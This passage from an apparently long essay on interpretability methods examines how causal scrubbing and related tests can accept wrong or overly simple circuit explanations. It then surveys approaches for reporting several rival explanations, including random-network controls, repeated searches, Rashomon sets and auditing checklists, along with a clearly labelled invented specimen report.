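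HyVE returns to the hypothesis stage only after a refutation. Once a hypothesis is supported, the agent moves on to the next component, even if another hypothesis would have passed the same test. HyVE therefore favours the first adequate explanation rather than the shortest, although these may often be the same if language models tend to propose simple explanations first. The loop would have to continue after its first success to measure how often a second hypothesis also passes.

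## What causal scrubbing can and cannot rule out

An agent that stops at the first hypothesis to pass a test needs a test that wrong hypotheses usually fail. Causal scrubbing is among the strictest that interpretability researchers have. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced it in 2022, when researchers mostly devised new checks for each study and relied on their own judgement to interpret the results. If a hypothesis is correct, replacing one activation with another that means the same thing under that hypothesis shouldn't hurt the model's performance. Causal scrubbing makes many such replacements at once and measures how much of the performance remains.

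### How the test works

A hypothesis consists of the model's graph, a smaller graph of the algorithm that the model supposedly carries out, and a mapping from each node of the small graph to a node of the model. Suppose a model receives three numbers and has to decide whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. Under the hypothesis, node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, and the output combines them with an OR. Node C also feeds into the output but doesn't matter. The test then runs as follows:

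1. Pick a random reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and note the right answer.
2. Start at the output and go through the nodes that feed into it. For each node that matters under the hypothesis, randomly pick another input that gives its feature the same value. For node A, (8, 0, 4) would do, because 8 is also greater than 3.
3. Repeat the step from that node, with the newly picked input as the reference, until you reach the model's input.
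4. For nodes that don't matter, use their activations on a completely random input.
5. Compute the model's output from this patchwork and compare it with the right answer for the original reference.

By the end, A may be working from (8, 0, 4), B from (1, 9, 2) and C from something unrelated, but the model should still answer as it does for (5, 6, 7). Averaging over many runs gives the scrubbed loss, and the usual score is the share of loss recovered:

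(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model).

L_model is the intact model's loss, and L_shuffled is its loss when the right answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. A hypothesis scores 100% if the swaps leave the average loss unchanged.

Using activations from real inputs also avoids a weakness of zero and mean ablation. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues imagine a model that normally relies on modules M1 and M2 but learned during training to switch to M3 whenever M2 is off. Setting M2's output to zero hurts performance little because M3 takes over, so M2 looks unimportant. Resampling, which replaces M2's output with its output on another input, hurts performance much more because M2 still appears to be working but carries the wrong information. Resampling might therefore reveal the importance of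 components that have backups, such as the name movers in the IOI circuit.

### A simple account that recovered 35%

Causal scrubbing has most clearly shown an explanation to be too simple in the case of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. If a passage mentions "Dursley" and later breaks off at "Mrs. Durs", an induction head helps the model predict "ley".

In the standard account, a previous-token head in an earlier layer marks each token with the token before it, so the first "ley" is marked as following "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head attends to the "ley" with that mark and copies it to the output. The induction head's query (what it tries to match) therefore depends only on the current token, its keys (what the query is compared with) only on the previous-token head, and its values (what it copies) only on the tokens themselves.

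*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on a small language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. On text where induction is likely to help, the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text. The percentages below are shares of that gap, first with only the queries, keys or values scrubbed, then with all three scrubbed together:

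| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads left unscrubbed for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
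| For queries, three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Each part of the standard account scored much higher when tested separately than the whole account did, so a researcher who had tested the parts one at a time could easily have overestimated the whole. The whole account recovered 35%, close to the 36% obtained by multiplying the parts' scores.

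Some of the additions only supply detail, but others contradict the original. If queries depend only on the current token, they can't also depend on the two tokens before it, so the short and long accounts are rivals by the standard used here.

Not all of the rise in the score reflects better understanding. The account that recovered 91% left the previous-token head and three others alone, so it made fewer claims about how they work. Chan and colleagues were unhappy with that and filled part of the gap with a specific claim, which lowered the score to 86%. They then added a rough rule for when the previous-token head attends to other tokens, for instance around certain quotation marks or after "a" and "an", and recovered 89%.

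This is better evidence about brevity than most of the circuit experiments, because the model, the data and the test stayed the same. The score rose from 35% to 76% as the researchers allowed information from more heads and positions. But some of the researchers who did the original work on induction heads guessed roughly how much the short account would recover before they saw the results. They evidently knew that it left a lot out, which a reader who had seen only the short account might not have realised.

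### When a good score hides a mistake

The other original study examined a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A balanced string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and never closes a bracket that isn't open. The hypothesis was that two attention heads check that the counts are equal and a third checks the nesting.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
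|---|---|---|
| Two heads check the numbers and one checks the nesting | 88% | 88% |
| The first two also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with details of how the first two heads get their information | 88% | 87% |
| The same, with details of how the third head gets its information | 84% | 88% |
| Both sets of details | 72% | 82% |

The simplest hypothesis recovered 88% even though it was wrong about what two of the heads do. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody could have told from this score that the hypothesis needed correcting. They found the mistake only by comparing it with the better hypothesis, which they had in mind because they had already studied the model in other ways. The simpler feature and the true one agree on most strings, and causal scrubbing penalises a wrong feature only where it differs from the true one.

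The percentages can also sound better than they are. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, which is 87% on the table's scale. Under the most detailed hypothesis, the scrubbed model had a loss of 1.22, which is worse. It still gets more answers right than a model that always answers "unbalanced" (82% against 74%), so it retains information about the brackets. Its loss is high mostly because it stays very confident when wrong.

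Adding detail to a hypothesis allows more swaps, which should normally lower the score. But when Chan and colleagues specified which parts of the model supply the third head's information at each position, the score rose from 77% to 84%. This head outputs "unbalanced" if it detects a problem at any position. With up to 40 positions taken from different strings, at least one was likely to signal a problem falsely. The more detailed hypothesis allowed each position's activation to be assembled from several strings, which weakened these false signals. They concluded that the improvement wasn't legitimate, because the hypothesis also implies that all the pieces could come from one string, and that version of the test would give 77% again.

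### The IOI circuit under a stricter test

The 26-head IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside it with average activations. Variengien, a co-author, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing. With the MLP layers left free, as in the original study, it recovered only 50%. When he also restricted many of the routes through the MLPs and other heads, it recovered 22%.

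These results varied a lot between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. With 100 prompts, though, the uncertainty in each average is only about 6 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the drop from 87%. Variengien suggests that the score dropped because resampling does more damage than averaging here and because causal scrubbing tests particular *paths* between heads. In the original test, a head in the circuit could still receive useful information from another by a route that the explanation doesn't mention.

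His best guess is that the circuit is one of the best *small* sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths matter and he has no succinct way to describe them. If he is right, the demand for a short explanation excluded part of the mechanism, though that part may not form a neat rival circuit. It could be many minor contributions that are hard to summarise.

### Programs with known workings

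A trained network's real algorithm is usually unknown, so a low score could come from a bad hypothesis or a bad test. Small artificial programs, whose algorithm is known, avoid this problem. One such program adds four digits from left to right, as ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3. The digits have 24 possible orders, and each gives a hypothesis about the program. Shuffling the right answers gives a mean squared error of 68.2. The correct order gives an error of 0, and so does the order with the first two digits swapped, because the running totals are the same. The other orders give higher errors, which generally increase with the number of running totals they get wrong.

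To see why, suppose the input is 4, 9, 6, 1. The program's first running total is 4 + 9 = 13. If the program added x0 and x2 first, as the hypothesis claims, the node for that total would hold 4 + 6 = 10, and its activation could be swapped with the one from the input 7, 0, 3, 5, where x0 and x2 also add up to 10. But on the second input the node holds 7 + 0 = 7, so the swap makes the program output 7 + 6 + 1 = 14 instead of the correct 20.

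Suppose a program receives two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x0 is less than 1/x1. The hypothesis that it checks whether x0 is greater than x1 passes causal scrubbing perfectly. The two checks always agree for positive numbers, so the hypothesis correctly describes what the program computes on these inputs. It is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that the program compares the digits directly. Outside the test data, the two checks can disagree. If x0 is 2 and x1 is −1, then x0 is greater than x1, but 1/2 is not less than −1.

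Adding detail to the hypothesis doesn't necessarily expose the error. Suppose the hypothesis has separate nodes for x0 and x1, mapped to nodes that actually hold 1/x0 and 1/x1. Two inputs with the same x0 also have the same 1/x0, so every swap leaves the node's value unchanged and the hypothesis passes again. Causal scrubbing checks only which inputs give a node the same value, not what that value is. It can tell merge sort from quicksort if the hypothesis breaks the procedure into steps, because the two methods produce different intermediate lists, but not if a single node stands for "sorts the list".

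### Errors that cancel

In these examples, the accepted hypothesis at least gives the right outputs. Causal scrubbing can also accept a hypothesis that gives wrong outputs, if the swaps improve performance on some inputs as much as they worsen it on others.

A program that should return the XOR of two bits but always returns the first bit is wrong half the time. The false hypothesis that it returns the second bit allows any swap that keeps the second bit the same. Those swaps make the first bit random, so the program is still wrong half the time and the loss doesn't change. This is a weak example because random answers would also be wrong half the time, so there is no loss to recover.

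A better example is a program that adds up a list of numbers but always gets a total that is 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Under a false hypothesis, the last number doesn't matter, so causal scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Real last number | Replacement | Share of runs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
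| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is 2, the same as before the swaps, so the false hypothesis still scores 100%. The program does much better than chance, since shuffling the answers gives an average error of 6. Mean *squared* error would have revealed the problem, because the swaps raise it from 4 to 6.

In an example from Chan and colleagues, induction heads add 10 to the right answer's score, inhibitory heads subtract 3, and other components add 3, for a total of 10. A shorter explanation that mentions only the induction heads also predicts 10, so it looks complete although it omits two real contributions. Adding only the inhibitory heads would lower the prediction to 7, so a researcher who improved the explanation one step at a time might reject a correct addition. Chan and colleagues don't expect such exact cancellation often, but they note that it becomes more likely if researchers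 keep adding helpful components until the total looks right.

Scrubbing with a false hypothesis can even give a model information that it lacks. In another of their examples, a model has to guess a bit that it can't compute. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, while in hard rounds a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" for 0 points in hard ones, so it averages 0.25 points. Suppose we test the false hypothesis that the model computes the correct answer in hard rounds. Causal scrubbing then replaces each hard-round output with the model's output on some other input that has the same supposed answer. About half of those inputs are easy rounds in which the model guessed that bit. The scrubbed model therefore gets half of the hard questions right and none wrong, and its average rises to about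 2.6. A score that far above the model's own would look suspicious, but in a larger hypothesis the gain could offset the points lost by leaving out a real mechanism.

### Three replies

One reply is to treat a pass as showing only that the hypothesis has survived one demanding experiment. Causal scrubbing derives a strong prediction from a hypothesis, that making all the permitted swaps at once won't change the model's average performance. If the prediction fails, something in the hypothesis is wrong. Even if it holds, other experiments that the hypothesis permits might still refute it.

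Comparing losses input by input before averaging can also expose the cancellation. In the example with the faulty sum, the expected error falls from 2 to 1 for lists that end in 1 and rises from 2 to 3 for those that end in −1. But the explanation then has to account for noise. Chan and colleagues prefer averages because they usually want to explain why a model does well, and random interference between features doesn't help explain that. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain success, but for someone who wants to predict a model's failures, the inputs on which the explanation and the model disagree may be the most important.

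The third reply is to let an adversary challenge the hypothesis. In Chan and colleagues' version, the adversary adds details to the hypothesis, and a swap is allowed only if both the original hypothesis and the additions permit it. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original left out something important. For the program that returns the first bit, the adversary can add that the first bit matters whenever the second is 1. The error rate then rises from 50% to 75%, which exposes the false hypothesis.

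But this adversary can't catch the faulty sum. Whatever feature it adds, if a list ending in 1 and one ending in −1 are still interchangeable, the errors of 0 and 4 still average 2, and if they aren't, every error is 2. A stronger adversary could also choose the direction of each swap. By always putting 1 in the last place, it would raise the average error from 2 to 3. Choosing the worst swaps makes the test harder to pass by luck, but the score may then be a poorer measure of how wrong a hypothesis is.

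Researchers may rewrite the model's graph in any form that gives the same outputs, but an adversary might need a rewrite that is incompatible with the original hypothesis. When Chan and colleagues wrote, nobody had worked out how to combine such a rewrite with the hypothesis.

### No reward for brevity, but an opening for vagueness

The scrubbing score doesn't account for a hypothesis's length. In one respect it favors longer hypotheses, because scrubbing never replaces a component completely at random if the hypothesis marks it as important. A hypothesis in which the whole model matters for everything always gets a full score.

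This makes causal scrubbing useful against explanations that are too small. In the network where nodes A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1 equally often, the output is 1 if either node is 1. With zero ablation, A alone passes as a complete circuit. Causal scrubbing tests the hypothesis that only A matters by replacing B's value with its value on a random input. When X is 0, B is then 1 half the time, and the output is wrong. The scrubbed network makes errors on a quarter of its runs, compared with half if the answers are shuffled, so the hypothesis recovers only 50%. B alone does equally badly, while the hypothesis with both nodes recovers 100%, so in this case the smallest hypothesis that passes is the right one.

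But a hypothesis can also be shortened by treating A and B as a single block that passes X along. This version also scores 100%, and its graph has fewer nodes, but it no longer specifies whether one of them passes X along or both do. At the extreme, the entire model can be one node that computes the answer. The bracket study used this as its 100% baseline. A researcher who chose the hypothesis with the fewest nodes among those that pass would always choose this single-node one.

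The freedom to rewrite the model's graph makes the problem worse. *Causal scrubbing* notes in an appendix that a researcher could replace a model's computation with a lookup table that lists the output for every input. This rewrite is allowed because the outputs are identical, but it explains nothing. The method is meant to check whether an interpretation is faithful, and researchers have to decide for themselves whether the interpretation is worth having.

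Chan and colleagues generally preferred specific explanations but hadn't found a way to reward them. They suggested a budget for how far a hypothesis may restrict the random swaps. Redwood has also experimented with penalizing the number of dimensions an explanation marks as relevant, alongside an adversary. The penalty brings back parsimony pressure, but only among explanations that also have to pass a strict test.

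Passing gives no information about hypotheses that nobody has tested. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* makes this point about a related method, in which researchers choose which matches between network and algorithm to test and may miss the real structure if they choose badly. Swaps within the dataset also cannot distinguish some rival hypotheses. If every IOI prompt begins "When Mary and John" and has John as the giver, the rules "output the name that occurs once" and "output the first name" allow exactly the same swaps, so they get the same score.

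### Interchange interventions and flexible maps

The main alternative to causal scrubbing is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions in which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Geiger (2025) describes both in the language of causal abstraction.

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions test different things. Suppose an explanation says that a network answers "yes" if either of two numbers is greater than 3, and that node A computes whether the first one is. On the input (5, 1), the answer is "yes". An interchange intervention might replace node A's output with its output on (2, 6). If the explanation is right, the network's answer should change to "no", because both conditions are now false. Causal scrubbing wouldn't make this swap, because the first number is greater than 3 in only one of the inputs. It makes only changes that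 should preserve the answer if the explanation is right. But an ordinary interchange intervention leaves the rest of the network running on the original input, so it does less to reveal whether the explanation has left out important components.

Interchange interventions also need a map from activations to the algorithm's variables, and the result depends on which kinds of map are allowed. Suppose a network computes XOR correctly and has a middle layer that just carries the two input bits, a and b. One map translates the layer into (a, b), with XOR still to be computed. Another translates it into (a, a XOR b), so the answer seems to be there already, but the map itself has computed it. Both maps are reversible, so a researcher can replace a XOR b with its value from another input and translate the result back into a pair of bits, and the network then gives the predicted output. Both interpretations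 therefore score 100%, although they place the XOR computation in different parts of the network.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. They also trained flexible maps on language models with random weights, which can't do the IOI task, and reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy for the IOI algorithm, so a perfect score with maps this flexible is not evidence about what a model has learned.

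The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps. In the XOR example, no linear map can turn the two bits into their XOR, so only the first reading, the correct one, remains. This restriction is also a form of parsimony pressure, applied to the translation rather than the algorithm. If a network stores a variable in a more complicated form, a linear map will miss it. A more flexible map could recover that variable, but it could also seem to recover variables the network doesn't store.

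Causal scrubbing needs no such map, but it also accepts both readings. If the hypothesis is that the middle layer holds the XOR, the test may swap the layer's activations on (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the output stays correct. Passing shows only that nothing except the XOR matters to the rest of the network, not that the network has computed the XOR by that point.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal et al., 2024) tries to address this kind of problem by proposing axioms for what counts as a valid interpretation. Roughly, each step of the description has to match the corresponding part of the network after translation, and replacing that part with the described step has to preserve the final output, with a small margin for error. Intermediate steps can then distinguish two algorithms with the same outputs, such as merge sort and quicksort, if the description is detailed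 enough. But the axioms also rely on a translation, so we still need to limit how much computation the translation may do.

### Where practice stands

Causal scrubbing is hard to apply to larger models partly because it requires inputs that match exactly. Redwood Research gives the example of a hypothesis about a first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 of a text and a surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one text on the web fits, so there is nothing to swap it with. Continuous features cause a similar problem, because two inputs rarely have exactly the same value. A looser version would allow approximate matches, but some questions about it remain open, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

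Most of the circuit studies discussed so far rely on faithfulness scores rather than causal scrubbing. The IOI circuit's drop from 87% to 50% shows how much the choice of test can matter. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, published in November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with mostly zero weights to make them easier to interpret. They found small circuits whose parts often had a clear meaning, and tested them by replacing everything outside the circuit with average activations. Even these circuits did not fully meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing.

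Some newer evaluations skip the model's internal graph and test whether an explanation helps predict what the model will do. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how a language model's behaviour would change after specific edits to its prompt. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This kind of test is much easier to apply to large models than causal scrubbing is, and explanations too vague to imply a definite prediction should do badly on it. But it can't distinguish between two mechanisms that respond to the edits in the same way.

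## How tools can report several explanations

When two mechanisms pass every available test, a tool can still report both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this should be normal practice. Before looking for an explanation, researchers would state three choices that most of them now leave implicit:

- The questions they want to answer about the network, and how much each one counts. "What does it output for this prompt?" is one such question, and "What would it output if we switched off this head?" is another.
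- The class of explanations they will consider, such as all circuits with at most 50 edges.
- The error measure, which compares the answers an explanation implies with the network's real answers.

Write N(q) for the network's real answer to question q, and e(q) for the answer that explanation e implies. The explanation's error is

L(e) = the average over q of D(N(q), e(q)),

where D is the error measure. If one explanation in the class has the lowest error, the researchers report that one. If several tie, they report all of them. With a limited number of prompts, nobody can be sure which explanations really tie, so in practice the output would be a confidence set. This is a list drawn up so that it has, say, a 95% chance of including the best explanation. Researchers should also report the lowest error itself, because every explanation on a list may be bad.

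Existing scores such as faithfulness and interchange-intervention accuracy already fit this scheme, each with its own set of questions. Researchers could still choose questions or a class that favour the explanation they like, but readers could see that they had. The paper works out a full set only for its network with two interchangeable nodes, so this part is a proposal rather than a tested tool.

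If a tool lists only the explanations that answer every question correctly, deleting questions can't shorten the list. Every explanation on it still qualifies, and any that failed only on the deleted questions are added. Deleting questions can shorten the list if the tool reports the explanations with the fewest errors. Suppose explanation A is wrong only on question 1 and explanation B only on question 2, so they tie. Deleting question 1 leaves A as the only best explanation, although the network hasn't changed. Real explanations nearly always make some errors, so readers also need to know which questions were deleted.

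### Controls with random networks

A long list is of little use if its entries would fit any network. To check this, researchers can run the same method on B copies of the network with randomised weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1).

A small p means that a random network would rarely score so well. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real network as one of the draws, so p can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1). This minimum is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100. With 20 copies, p can therefore fall below the usual 5% threshold only if none of them scores as well as the real network.

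*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to BERT, an older language model. Linear probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish these probes from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain this information. Much of it is already present in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the control measures what the trained layers add.

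The flexible maps that matched the IOI algorithm to random language models would fail such a test, because p = 1 if every random copy also scores 100%.

The test doesn't help to choose between rival explanations that both pass it. If two heads each learned to do the same job, a circuit with either head could beat every random network. The controls remove wrong explanations from the list, but finding valid ones that are missing takes a different kind of search.

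### Searching more than once

The simplest approach is to repeat the search with new seeds or resampled prompts. In research on rule-based predictive models, *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) notes that refitting to resampled data usually recovers only some of the good models, though enough to calculate useful statistics about them. Rare explanations are easy to miss, since a search that finds a given explanation in 2% of runs has a 45% chance of never finding it in 40 runs. Repeating the search also doesn't remove any preference it has for small circuits.

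*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten versions of Pythia-160m that differed only in the training seed. All ten did the IOI task with 91–99% accuracy. For each version, the paper looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose outputs, when swapped in from another prompt, make the model give that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. Two versions needed one head, four needed two, three needed three, and the smallest set found for the last had five. Each result describes a different network, so these aren't rival explanations, but a circuit found in one version may be wrong for another version of the same model.

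Researchers can test every combination of components if the group is small enough. He et al. tested all 16,384 subsets of 14 influential heads in GPT-2 small. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does the same with groups of neurons in three families of language models, to see how much of a group is necessary and whether separate parts of it can each perform the same function. This method finds every alternative within the chosen group, but it can't find those that use components outside it.

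Researchers can also search deliberately for different circuits, as Chen and colleagues did by penalising edges that an earlier circuit had used. Such a search has no natural stopping point, because the penalty favours different circuits whether or not another mechanism exists.

### Rewarding each circuit for what it adds

Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn the whole family of minimal circuits. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program makes proposals and gradually makes more of the kind that earn rewards. Each proposal is a set of components, and a checker reports only whether that set is sufficient. A "minimal witness" is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set.

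Suppose a network can do a task with component A alone, or with B and C together. The program proposes three circuits that all work:

| Proposed circuit | Reward for success | Success minus 0.1 per component | Credit for what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

If the program is rewarded only for success, including useless components doesn't reduce its reward. The size penalty makes A the best proposal, so a program that maximises its reward will propose A every time. The penalty also reduces the reward equally for "B and C", a real rival, and "A and B", which is just A with an unnecessary component.

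The last column uses a different idea. If adding components never breaks a working circuit, then a circuit that works guarantees that every larger circuit containing it works too. Each proposal earns credit for the guarantees that would disappear without it. Without A, nothing would guarantee that "A" and "A and C" work, so it earns 2. Only "B and C" guarantees itself, so it earns 1. "A and B" guarantees nothing that A doesn't already cover. (The real method weights the guarantees, but the principle is the same.)

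Tsui and colleagues first tested the method on logic formulas with 14 variables and an average of 18.1 minimal sets each, all known in advance:

| Method | Minimal sets found | Average size of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, success only | 0 | 12.0 |
| Standard training with a size penalty | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Sampling in proportion to reward, with a size penalty | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Credit for what each set adds | 12.1 | 4.0 |

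This is one of the clearest examples of parsimony pressure hiding rival explanations, because the right answers are known and the size penalty leads the program to repeat the smallest one. Without the penalty, the program proposes sets containing nearly every variable and still misses the rivals. It finds them only when the reward compares proposals with each other.

In the second test, on chemistry, the program had to find which reaction conditions to change so that two molecules would combine with a good yield. For pairs of molecules it hadn't seen in training, it found 48% of the minimal sets, compared with 67% when Tsui and colleagues trained a separate program for each pair. The researchers generated much of the reaction data from chemical rules, so this tests the search more than the chemistry.

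The third test used Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight language model, on ten subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The components were the model's 476 attention heads and MLP blocks. The new method found an average of 8.9 circuits per subject, while a search in the style of ACDC returned one. In three subjects that the paper shows in detail, the circuits had little in common:

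| Circuits found | Components used by at least one | Components used by all |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 189 | 7 |
| 10 | 230 | 15 |
| 8 | 136 | 10 |

These circuits had to reproduce at least 80% of the model's behaviour, measured by KL divergence, on the prompts used to find them. On new questions they reproduced only 38%, and the ACDC circuits 42%. Many of the circuits may therefore fit those prompts rather than the subject, and a stricter check with more prompts could make the list much shorter. Tsui and colleagues checked only local minimality, because adding a component can break a working circuit in this model.

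A family of minimal circuits can also be misread. If heads A and B can each do the same job alone, they appear in separate circuits but never together in one, so a reader could easily conclude that the model uses one or the other when both are active.

### Near-equal predictive models

Researchers who build predictive models have studied a similar problem for longer. Many models can predict the same data about equally well but in different ways. This is called the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A Rashomon set contains every model that scores within a chosen tolerance of the best one. In interpretability, the equivalent set would contain every explanation that fits the network's behaviour about as well as the best one.

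*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) illustrates the effect with simulated credit scores that follow a simple formula with four inputs. Li trained several kinds of model, all with low error, and measured how important each input was in each model. In the real formula, the share of available credit in use matters slightly more (25.0) than the number of missed payments (24.0). One of the neural networks reversed that order, with 22.6 for credit use and 25.4 for missed payments.

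Decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions, are among the few types of model for which researchers can list every version that performs nearly as well as the best one. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) does this exactly for data with continuous measurements. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026), by the same team, approximates the set with far less time and memory, and regularly recovers almost all of it. No comparable method exists for the circuits of a language model, where there are far too many candidates to list.

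These sets have some parsimony pressure built in, so a list of "all" good explanations can still leave out long ones. Heile and colleagues include a tree if its regularised loss is close to the best, and regularised loss is normally error plus a penalty for size. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per leaf and the tolerance is 0.02. A tree that is as accurate as the best-scoring one but has three more leaves scores 0.03 worse, so it isn't included.

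*CASHomon Sets* (2026) builds Rashomon sets that span several kinds of model and finds that the importance of an input can vary substantially from one kind to another. A list limited to one kind of model may therefore understate how much importance varies. Similarly, a list of explanations restricted to linear maps can understate how much the possible explanations differ.

### Choosing the next experiment

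Once there is a list, the next experiment should be one on which its entries disagree. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and a certain result has probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Observing it moves the odds from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1 in favour of the first:

new odds = old odds × (probability under the first / probability under the second).

If two hypotheses both give a result a probability of 0.9, observing that result does not help us choose between them. The labelling agent made the mistake of choosing an uninformative test when it planned to disrupt a layer of a spam detector, since both hypotheses implied that performance would fall.

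He and colleagues provide a way to estimate how many trials an experiment will need. If the result has probability p under the true hypothesis and r under its rival, each trial gives an average of

D = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

units of evidence. To confirm the true hypothesis with at most a 5% chance of error, a researcher needs an average of at least ln(1/0.05)/D ≈ 3/D trials:

| Probability under the true hypothesis | Probability under its rival | Odds after one such result | Minimum average number of trials |
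|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 9 to 8 | 82 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 | no number is enough |

A better measurement can help far more than extra trials. He and colleagues constructed two small noisy networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs had identical probabilities for every input at the moment of measurement, so no number of input–output trials at that moment could tell them apart. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 took about 17 trials when recording a single internal unit and about four when recording all four units.

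When there are three or more hypotheses, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests choosing the questions that most reduce overall uncertainty. This works only if each hypothesis is specific enough to imply probabilities for the possible answers. "This head is involved in grammar" is too vague because it doesn't predict any particular result.

### A specimen report

The following report is invented, including the model and all the figures. It shows what a reader might receive instead of a single circuit.

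*Behaviour:* a small language model chooses "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinets".

*Questions asked:* which verb the model prefers on 2,000 such phrases, with everything outside the candidate circuit set to its average activation.

*Explanations allowed:* circuits of up to 60 edges, with a stated role for each head.

The error is the share of phrases on which the circuit and the model prefer different verbs. The list includes every candidate found whose error is within two percentage points of the lowest.

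The search consisted of 40 runs with different seeds and resampled phrases. None of 99 randomised networks produced a circuit that fitted as well as any of those from the search (p = 0.01).

| Candidate | Agreement with the model (95% interval) | Edges | Accuracy if head 5 is ablated in the full model | Accuracy if head 7 is ablated in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: head 5 copies the number of the first noun | 95.1% (94.2–96.0) | 14 | should fall | should not change |
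| B: head 7 copies the number of the subject | 95.6% (94.7–96.5) | 19 | should not change | should fall |
| C: both heads do this, and either is enough | 96.2% (95.4–97.0) | 31 | should not change | should not change |

*Next experiment:* ablate each head separately in the full model. The last two columns give the predictions.

The tests did not cover phrases in which the first noun isn't the subject, such as "Near the cabinets, the key", or circuits with more than 60 edges. They also did not check whether a backup head takes over after an ablation, which could make A or B look like C.

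A tool that returned the smallest circuit within the tolerance would have reported only A. The longer report takes perhaps a minute more to read, but it shows that the phrases can't distinguish "first noun" from "subject", which matters more than the difference between 14 and 31 edges.

### Checklists for circuit claims

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose a checklist for claims about minimal circuits. A language model reads a written explanation and marks whether it provides evidence on ten points:

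1. It claims to have found a minimal or sparse circuit.
2. The circuit is sufficient for the task.
3. The circuit's parts are necessary.
4. The circuit is small.
5. The results hold on new or shifted data.
6. The examples aren't cherry-picked.
7. Interventions support the causal claims.
8. The method fails on random or scrambled controls, as it should.
9. The result is stable across several seeds.
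10. The researchers explored ties during pruning, where removing either of two components would have done equally little harm.

Their example, a toy explanation of the IOI task, passes the first eight and fails the last two, which are the most likely to reveal rival explanations. Lan and colleagues point out that a circuit that fails those two may be one of several equally plausible solutions.

The checklist could also add to parsimony pressure. Points 1 and 4 reward smallness, and no point requires a comparison with a specific rival. A circuit that includes two redundant heads could fail point 3. Elsewhere in the paper, Lan and colleagues do recommend testing alternative hypotheses, and they warn that models may not tend towards elegant algorithms. They also caution that passing a checklist doesn't prove a claim. This checklist covers the write-up, so a badly run experiment could pass if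 it was described well.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state rival explanations openly. A claim should specify the quantity the study measures, the interventions it allows, and the equivalence class (the set of hypotheses the evidence can't distinguish). For example, if ablating a circuit reduces a behaviour on the tested prompts, the study has measured the effect of that ablation but hasn't shown that the behaviour depends on that circuit alone.

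### What readers do with several answers

No study seems to have tested whether readers understand a network better when they are given several rival mechanisms for it. The nearest evidence, from research on predictive models and decision aids, is mixed.

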